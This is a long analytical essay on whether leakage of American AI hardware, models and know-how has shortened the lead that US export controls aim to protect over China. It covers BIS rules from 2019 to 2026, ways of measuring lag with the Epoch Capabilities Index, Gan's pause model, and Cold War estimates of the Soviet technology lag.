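# Whether leaked AI capabilities have shortened the lead that export controls protect

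## How United States export controls on AI are meant to preserve a lead

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the machines that make them, chiefly to China. Companies need a government license to ship a listed item to a listed country or customer, and the government may refuse to grant one. One aim is to keep China's AI developers behind those of the United States. The size of the US lead is disputed, as is how much it has been reduced by leakage, the transfer of American hardware, models or know-how to Chinese developers. One claim is that leakage has cut the lead from 8–10 years to 2–4 years.

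### Why the controls fall mainly on chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. In training, the developer's computers run trillions of words of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that come next, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, but the weights no longer change. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and its fast memory and fast links to other chips allow tens of thousands of chips to work on a single model.

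The computing power needed to train and run a model is usually called compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), and running takes two. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H100 would need some 8,000 years to train the model, while 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. A handful of smuggled chips is therefore of little use for training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Producing an answer takes far less compute than training, but the total grows with the number of users, so the supply of chips also limits how many people or automated agents a country's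 models can serve.

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical, expensive and countable, and because few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A model's weights are a file, and the 400 billion weights in the example, at two bytes each, take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them.

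AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, warns companies that rent out computing power. If they help a foreign customer train a controlled model, BIS says, there is a "substantial risk" that the weights will be sent abroad without a license because of "their digital nature".

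Enforcing the controls is still not easy. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under President Biden, defended its capacity at a 2022 event held by CNAS, a Washington think tank (transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*). He had one export control officer in Beijing, but he said some 200 agents, the FBI and the intelligence agencies supported that officer.

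BIS can control goods, software and technology of American origin. It can also control certain activities of "US persons", so an American engineer may need permission to service a machine in a Chinese factory. Its authority extends furthest through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made item if American technology or software went into making it. Estevez explained that, in practice, a Chinese company can design an advanced AI chip, but TSMC may not manufacture it and sell it back to the company.

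### The rules from 2019 to 2026

- 2019: The Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and nobody else makes them.
- October 2022: BIS restricted both AI chips and chipmaking equipment in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The equipment lines, as Estevez described them, ran at 14 nanometres and below for logic chips, with separate limits for two kinds of memory. The rule also covered parts that China would need to build such equipment itself. It left older chips alone, the kind that go into washing machines and airbags. BIS (2022) phased the rule in, starting with equipment on 7 October, then the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chips on 21 October.
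- October 2023: BIS changed the test for a controlled chip. It had counted a chip's speed of communication with other chips, and Nvidia had answered with versions for China that had slower links. The new test used performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop chips reaching China through third parties, and added more chipmaking equipment.
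- December 2024: A further revision brought in new foreign direct product rules and tighter limits on equipment and on advanced chip products, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) summarises. Among the additions was high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps AI chips supplied with data.
- January 2025: In its last week the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on model weights.
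- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The earlier chip controls on China stayed in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved customers in China.
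- November 2026: BIS tightened again, this time against Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The same rule formally rescinded the Framework. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The United States has mostly tightened its controls, with the H200 decision as the clear exception. It has tried to control the models as well as the hardware only once, in the Framework of January 2025.

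### The Diffusion Framework and its exemption for published weights

For chips, the Framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could receive them more or less freely. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, BIS would presume that a licence should be refused. Every other country had a national quota. A trusted cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, but BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) required it to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* the worry that Chinese companies could still rent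 advanced chips from cloud providers or use data centres in places such as Malaysia, which was the reason for these limits.

The control on weights applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about the size of the worked example above. It also covered some models trained outside the United States on chips made with American technology, and it still applied after a model was modified. Data-centre operators had to treat the weights as high-security information. If someone could in principle copy a model's weights out through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to narrow and secure that interface.

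The control did not cover weights that a developer had published. It also exempted the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training had exceeded the threshold. The reasoning was that licensing a file achieves little when people can download a better one for free. Estevez had applied the same reasoning to hardware in 2022, when he said that stopping an American company from shipping something "ubiquitous in the world" achieves nothing.

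But the second exemption tied the control to whatever anyone chose to publish. Each time a stronger open-weight model came out, the closed models that fell below it were no longer controlled, without any theft or smuggling. The Framework therefore protected only the distance between the best closed models and the best published one. The control also applied to the model file, not to the answers a model gives. The conditions for data-centre operators still allowed customers to use models over the internet, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a more capable one) requires that access.

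BIS never enforced the AI diffusion rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS began the rescission on 13 May. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the legal text remained in place for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights along with the rest. The enforced controls have applied to chips and equipment, so the protection of closed weights has depended on their owners' security and the ordinary law against theft.

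### What officials have said the controls are for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the controls' purpose on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip and equipment rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". Because so much else depends on certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Elsewhere, the speech lists AI among the computing technologies that matter to the economy and the military, but the sentence about the lead refers to foundational technologies such as chips, so citing it as a target for AI models stretches its meaning.

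Export limits meant to preserve a maximal lead stay fixed, whereas limits on a sliding scale rise as technology advances, so that last decade's best chip eventually becomes an acceptable export. At the CNAS event, CNAS researcher Paul Scharre asked Estevez whether the new chip limits would rise over time, and Estevez answered that he expected them to stay fixed. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the chips Americans can buy and those BIS will let China buy grows every year that American chips improve. The H200 decision of December 2025 departed from the fixed limit.

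Officials have given several reasons for wanting a lead at all, and these come down to three purposes that people often run together.

The narrowest aim of the controls is to deny China's military the use of American technology. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes BIS as saying that the October 2022 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Estevez spoke of sensors, radar, precision-guided weapons and the AI that China uses to watch its own population. He insisted that the rules were "purely about national security" and had nothing to do with the economic destruction of China. The rules also cover civilian buyers, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system and a seller cannot tell which it will be.

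A broader purpose of the controls is to slow China's AI industry as a whole. Officials have been reluctant to acknowledge it, though some of their language suggests it. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes the Biden administration's declared strategy as maintaining "an enduring competitive edge" over China. Sullivan praised the controls on Russia for imposing costs on an adversary, and *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted his speech as a shift from staying ahead of rivals to degrading their battlefield capabilities. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment told Estevez that the rule would foreseeably do large-scale damage to China's economy, perhaps more than to its military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He also maintained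 that the rule affected only a small, high-end part of the chip business. Both men may be right, since a measure can have a military motive and still work by holding back a civilian industry.

Critics thought the rules were so broad that they would backfire. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* reports their argument that Chinese designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not improve because they had too few customers. A ban on Nvidia's chips, the critics argued, would give them the customers they needed. Estevez took a version of this argument seriously when Bateman raised it. He said China was investing heavily in making its own chips and that he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity". The limits on components for chipmaking tools were meant partly to slow that effort.

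If China will eventually make its own substitutes, the controls can only buy time. Estevez came close to saying this. He said the United States was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead but was "now just trying to keep ahead", and that it had slowed China down enough for the moment. He described the controls as a defence, alongside an offence in which the United States and its allies would use the time to advance their own technology. The offence included the CHIPS Act, with $52 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research.

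Later texts add to the list of dangers but do not settle on one of the three purposes. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress tied national security to American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. BIS (2026), which announces the November 2026 rule, presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, but also commits to promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial use. That commitment is hard to reconcile with a lead "as large as possible", since every advanced chip sold to a rival adds to the rival's compute.

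The three purposes require different evidence. Assessing military denial requires knowing which chips the Chinese armed forces have and how they use them. Assessing whether the controls have slowed an industry requires comparing its growth with what it would have been without them. A length of time is the natural measure only when the purpose is to buy time, and a government then also has to decide how much time it needs and for what.

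Neither Sullivan in his speech, nor Estevez at CNAS, nor BIS in its announcements of January 2025 and November 2026 gave the intended lead in years. The "three-year roadmap" in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) refers to chip quotas. The closest thing to a figure is Sullivan's abandoned aim of staying "a couple of generations" ahead. Chipmakers have introduced a new manufacturing generation roughly every two to three years, so that aim would have meant a lead of about four to six years in chips. The aim that replaced it, a lead "as large as possible", can't be converted into a number.

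## What it means to be so many months or years ahead

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington in 2026 how far ahead of China would be far enough. None had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because "ahead" can refer to several quantities, and a change that increases one can reduce another.

### Gap, lag, catch-up time and lead window

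Suppose the best model in the leading country scores 158 on some scale of ability, and the best model in the country behind it scores 150.

- The capability gap is the distance between the two on the scale, here 8 points.
- The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. If the leader's first model to score 150 came out ten months ago, the lag is ten months.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach 158, the leader's present level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines it from the leader's side, as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead.
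- The lead window is the period in which the leader has a capability that the follower lacks and can act on that advantage. Say the leader's model can break into a certain kind of network in January, its agencies start using it in April, and the follower has an equal model in July. The window is then three months long.

Analysts can measure a lag from past events, but they have to forecast a catch-up time. In the network example, the follower's lag in July is six months, which is the whole time the leader had that ability to itself. A measured lag is therefore an upper limit on how long the leader had a capability to itself before the follower matched it. The catch-up time is an estimate of how much longer the leader will have its newest capability to itself.

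Both times come from dividing the gap by a pace:

lag ≈ gap ÷ the leader's average pace when it crossed that stretch

catch-up time ≈ gap ÷ the follower's average pace when it crosses the same stretch

A follower measured to be six months behind will take six months to reach the leader's current level only if it advances as fast as the leader did.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns test results into one score

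These calculations need a scale that works across several years, and no single test provides one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the best models tend to get nearly everything right on a benchmark, or standard test, within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. One edition used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

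The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results, without release dates or compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

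The effect of an 8-point gap on scores depends on the test. Epoch rates ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, as equally difficult, at 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. If the follower is 4 points below that difficulty and the leader is 4 points above it, the formula gives the follower 30% and the leader 70% on ARC-AGI, compared with 42% and 58% on WeirdML.

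### How the pace of progress changes the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A leader needs 12 months to gain 8 points at the earlier pace and about 6.4 months at the later one. The lag of a follower that stayed exactly 8 points behind throughout would therefore have nearly halved, without any leakage and without the follower getting any closer in ability. Even if the gap had widened to 12 points, the lag would have shortened to 9.6 months at the later pace.

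To stay 8 points behind a leader that speeds up, though, the follower has to speed up by the same amount. If it had continued at 8 points a year, its lag would have stayed at 12 months for the first year after the change and then grown to almost 18 months by the end of the second. So a shorter lag shows that the follower accelerated, but not why. The follower may have made the same discoveries itself, read about them in published papers or copied them from the leader's models.

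A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from September 2026, shows a sharper acceleration. It estimates a pace of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 6 points a year for models that don't. At those rates, a constant gap of 8 points shrinks from a lag of 16 months to one of about 7 months. The acceleration may not hold for every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures, but these three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

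The formula is also only approximate, because the frontier moves in steps. If a follower releases a model on 1 April 2026 that scores 150.2, the first American model at that level in Epoch's table is GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October 2025, and the lag is almost six months. If the model scores 150.4, the first is Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November, and the lag is six weeks shorter, at under four and a half months. Such steps probably explain part of a mismatch in Epoch's averages. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, but at the long-run pace an 8-point gap would mean a lag of six or seven months.

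Faster progress also makes each month of lag more serious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. If that length doubles every four months, a follower six months behind is behind by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so when the leader's model can handle a 14-hour task, the follower's can handle one of about 5 hours. If the length doubles every seven months, the same lag is a factor of 1.8, and the follower's model can handle a task of nearly 8 hours. If the lag falls from 12 months to six in a period of rapid progress, a government can't conclude that its advantage has halved.

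### What happens to a lead when both sides stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI before one of them had too much to gain from cheating. His model is useful more generally because the gap, the lag and the catch-up time are entirely different quantities in it.

The model covers a future period. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from one to the other in 18 months. The follower advances in two ways:

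follower's pace = own research + δ × gap

The follower's own research depends on its compute and on how good its models already are, since better models help with research. The second term, diffusion, is the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in the main calibration). Gan models hardware restrictions as cuts in own research and better security as cuts in diffusion. Smuggled chips would therefore add to own research, and stolen methods to diffusion.

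If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion shrinks with it, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly on its own. Gan solves a simple case in which own research has a constant speed a and the gap at the halt is G. The follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G ÷ (a + δG). If u is δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, then the catch-up time divided by the lag is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u. This is always more than 1, and it rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

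Gan assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The catch-up time is twice the lag, which requires u to be about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's progress would come from diffusion. In the full model, with growing compute, the share is 81%. Gan derived the share from the two assumed times and nobody measured it, so it isn't evidence that Chinese developers get four-fifths of their progress from American ones. With the same catch-up time, a lag of four months would imply a share of 94%, and a lag of eight months 58%.

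During a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the model. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts early, but it has more chips, so it can catch up faster. The last column below gives Gan's catch-up times, and the lags follow from the definition.

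| Months into the pause | Capability gap | Lag | Catch-up time if the follower cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | unchanged | 18 months | 8.61 months |
| 24 | unchanged | 30 months | 5.74 months |

The lag grows by a month every month because more time has passed since the leader reached the follower's level. Meanwhile, the time available for the leader to respond to cheating falls by half. An official who watched only the lag would think the position was getting safer.

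Catch-up times also differ between followers with the same lag. With a six-month lag at the start of the pause, Gan's main follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion needs 6.0 months. One with equal compute and no diffusion needs 4.4, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress. The main follower is much weaker than either, with its own research equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce.

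The model also gives a rough idea of how much time controls could add. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Which of these works best depends on the starting assumptions. In the simple case, a 10% cut in either own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months if the lag is six months. If the lag is eight months and the catch-up time is still 12, cutting own research adds about 0.8 months and cutting diffusion adds about 0.4. If the lag is four months, cutting own research adds about 0.4 months and cutting diffusion adds about 0.8.

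I would put little weight on any of these figures as forecasts, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. In the model, the follower's research programme follows a fixed path, and compute grows at the same rate whatever the two governments do. The fall in catch-up time is more robust than the individual figures. With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.80 after two years.

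Gan's conclusion about treaties also depends on assumptions about what each government values and what monitoring costs. In his main example, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.89 months, which runs out in month 18.9. The conclusion also assumes that being overtaken matters in itself. If the leader did nothing for the full 36 months of the pause, the follower would pass the leader's frozen model, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, and the same condition distinguishes a lead window from a lag.

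### Models, chips and weapons each have their own lag

Anyone who states a lead in years also has to specify what the lead is in. Qian complains that people debating AI in Washington confuse the capability of frontier models with inputs such as electricity, talent and data, and with how companies and consumers later use the models. At least four things matter for export controls, and a country can be behind by a different length of time in each.

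Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them, but unreleased models may matter more. A developer can use its best model for its own research, or give it to a government, months before the public sees it. The lag between released models doesn't directly measure that advantage.

A country's lag in chips can refer to what its factories can make or to how much compute its developers have. The first is usually measured in manufacturing generations and the second as a ratio. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the largest American site had doubled in capacity every six months, that ratio would equal a lag of about 23 months. This lag does not measure how soon Huawei could build a bigger data centre.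 A lag in manufacturing also does not imply the same lag in models, since developers can train on chips that their own country cannot make.

AI advances reach fielded military systems last, because armed forces have to test a model, build it into equipment and train people to use it. A country with a weaker model could have the better weapon if it completes these steps faster.

### Why measured lags are uncertain

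Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023. An error of two or three months is large by comparison, and several sources of error are at least that big.

Release dates record when a company chose to publish a model, which may be long after it finished training. If the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower for one, the lag between releases understates the lag between finished models by four months. If both wait equally long, the two lags are equal. Public dates can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's table, for example, gives "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" a release date of 25 January 2024.

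Outsiders can score an unreleased model only if its developer publishes results. An extended version of the index by Epoch AI includes some unreleased models, such as DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, but not those that either country keeps secret. Secret American models would make the true lag longer than the measured one, and secret Chinese models would make it shorter.

The scores are estimates. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score in the September 2026 data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Comparisons between two models may be somewhat more certain than this suggests, because the models share many tests and some of the same error. Revisions can also change the gap between models. Epoch AI once described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the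 September 2026 data those two models are 2.9 points apart.

Developers also tune their models to the tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the tasks that are easiest to train on resemble those that are easiest to test. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag by comparing when the first open and first closed models reached each of a series of score thresholds. It argues that the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and care relatively less about benchmark scores, so open models are probably further behind in real work than on tests. That is plausible, but it is inferred from incentives rather than measured. High scores can certainly mislead about usefulness. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard it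 expects of an employee.

A test that is too easy for two models understates the gap between them. On ARC-AGI, the formula gives an expected score of 97% to a follower 16 points above the test's difficulty and 99% to a leader 8 points above that. In the middle of the range, the same 8-point gap separates scores of 30% and 70%. Tests that are too hard also understate gaps. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a mock competition paper, so neither test is much use for ranking models near GPT-4's level. To limit the problem, Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

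The choice of tests affects the result even when none of them is saturated, which is why Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with four months on the general index. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to a government that mainly fears cyberattacks.

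## The claim that the lead fell from eight to ten years to two to four

The claim that leakage cut the American lead from 8–10 years to 2–4 has no known primary source, so it can only be judged by comparing its figures with other evidence. It has three premises: that the lead was once 8–10 years, that it is now 2–4 years, and that leakage caused the fall. It doesn't specify whether the lead was in AI models, chip design, chip manufacturing or weapons in service, all of which are plausible.

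Any version of the claim implies a very fast follower. Suppose the lead fell from nine years to three between October 2022, when the main chip controls began, and October 2026. The follower would have gone from the leader's level of October 2013 to the leader's level of October 2023. It would have made in four years the progress that took the leader ten, which is two and a half times the leader's pace. Other values within the two ranges give a pace between two and three times the leader's. If the fall took ten years instead of four, the follower would still have had to advance about 1.6 times as fast as the leader did.

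### Which technology the figures could describe

Neither figure describes the lead in AI models. A developer eight to ten years behind in October 2022 would have been at the American level of 2012–2014, when the best systems were learning to recognise objects in photographs. But Huawei had presented PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Huawei trained the largest version on much less text, so the lag was probably longer than eleven months, but it was far less than eight years.

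A lag of two to four years today would put the best Chinese models between the American level of late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that of late 2024, when it released the reasoning model o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached roughly the level of o1 with its R1 model in January 2025. City Journal counts this as a lag of one month, but OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so the lag was really about four months, still far less than two years. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months.

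Leakage doesn't make the claim true for models either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow closely after American developers. The second figure assumes that China loses legitimate ways of following, such as reading published research, as well as distillation and theft, so even without any leakage the estimated lead is far below eight years.

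For chip design, the low end of the later estimate, two years, is roughly right. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Bloomberg in June 2025 that Huawei was at most two years behind the leading American designs. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that week that his company was "a generation ahead". Both men were arguing for fewer restrictions on American chip sales, and a small lead supports that argument.

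The earlier figure of eight to ten years does not fit chip design. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019 with a stated peak of 256 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, had a peak of about 125 trillion, and its A100, from 2020, had 312 trillion. Peak speed does not measure software or the links between chips, where Nvidia was well ahead, but a company eight years behind in design could not have designed the Ascend 910. Huawei still needed TSMC to manufacture the chip, which is why a lead in design is easy to confuse with a lead in manufacturing.

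In manufacturing, a lag of 2–4 years is at best the optimistic end of the range for China. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* notes that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory, about four years after South Korean companies began shipping it in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. But the manufacturing lag was not obviously longer before the controls. SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, started volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, some four years after TSMC introduced its comparable process. The figure of 8–10 years may refer to lithography machines, where the lag is longer, but in that case the lead has not fallen to 2–4 years.

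The later figure of two to four years also happens to fit the gap in total computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Sixteen is four doublings, so the United States had China's present amount two years ago if the American stock doubles every six months, or four years ago if it doubles every year. There is no sign that this lag was ever 8–10 years, or that it has been shrinking. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits six years of restrictions with giving the United States "a commanding lead in key dimensions" of the competition.

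If the American lead was once 8–10 years, it was most likely in weapons in service. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, entered service in 2005, and its nearest Chinese counterpart, the J-20, in 2017. Scharre (2026) describes American leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons as belonging to past eras and expects no such lead in drones and AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) found that China had been a successful "fast follower" in military technology and already led in several fields. Because each country leads in some weapons, a single figure of 2–4 years can't describe the gap between them.

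Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments has good evidence of how far China lags in military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) warns that it is difficult to form a full picture of where either military stands. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models is close to meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology.

So the first two premises are not both true of any single technology. Someone could get both figures by taking 8–10 years from fighter aircraft or lithography machines and 2–4 years from chips, but the difference would then come from comparing different technologies rather than from a shrinking lead.

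### How Western governments estimated the Soviet lag

During the Cold War, people commonly estimated leads of five to ten years, and just as commonly thought that leakage was eroding them. The United States and its allies agreed what to withhold from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom restricted "machines and blueprints", as *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts it, so its members had to decide which exports would shorten their lead the most.

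The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, tried to answer that question in 1976. Its task force, under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, looked mainly at how know-how moves and did not try to calculate one overall lead. The Bucy report recommended controlling design and manufacturing skills more tightly than finished products, because a buyer who receives a complete factory and training can go on making the product without having to work out how to copy a finished one. To protect American lead time, the task force would have refused exports that gave the recipient a revolutionary advance and allowed those that gave only an evolutionary one.

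Analysts usually estimated a lag in years by matching a Soviet product with the first comparable Western one. For example, IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing its ES series around 1972, a lag of about eight years. That lag was also the result of successful leakage, since the ES series copied IBM's design.

The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reports that Western experts generally put the Soviet lag in information technology at "five to 10 years or more", with hardware in better condition than software. Other American estimates from the late 1980s gave the same range for many kinds of computer technology. The Pentagon often rated basic technologies as American superior, equal or Soviet superior instead of estimating a lag in years. Its published tables used arrows to show which way each technology was moving, and it compared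 weapons already in service separately.

That separation mattered because a technology takes years to reach the field. A secret 1983 intelligence estimate, which the CIA later released in *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the typical time from when a technology is ready for a weapons programme to when it is deployed at five to 12 years. Two countries could therefore have the same technology in their laboratories and still be a decade apart in the weapons they had deployed.

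### How much lead the Soviet Union gained from Western technology

In the 1980s, the American government repeatedly warned that the lead was shrinking. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) described a centrally coordinated programme that used legal purchases and scientific agreements where possible and spies otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) summarised the CIA's list of likely targets, including computer designs and "complete industrial processes" for making microelectronics. An article in the files of the CIA (1984) said that the United States was still ahead in most critical technologies but that its "lead times" had shrunk, without saying by how many years.

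The most detailed account, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), concluded that the Soviet effort had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every key area, above all in microelectronics. Some of the evidence came from Soviet documents that Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, had passed to French intelligence. The paper estimated that about 5,000 Soviet military projects a year benefited from Western material. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), American officials complained that the Soviet Union had managed to "shave years off" its weapons programmes.

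There was strong evidence that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence of how much time this saved. A 1982 press report, *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, described a company that Soviet agents had set up in the United States to export $10 million worth of equipment for making microprocessors, and noted disagreement about how much such transfers had damaged national security. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *High Tech Heist*, former CIA officer Harry Rositzke said it was difficult to judge what stolen information was worth to Soviet engineers. He contrasted it with a whole factory bought from Fiat, which "worked" once it was there.

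Some official claims measured the benefit in money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* repeated an estimate, presented to Congress, that acquired technology had saved the Soviet Union well over $100 billion in military research and development. Such a figure depends on whether the Soviet Union would have tried to develop the same technology itself, and how much it would have spent. It doesn't convert into years of lead, because a government that saves money on one project might not spend it on another.

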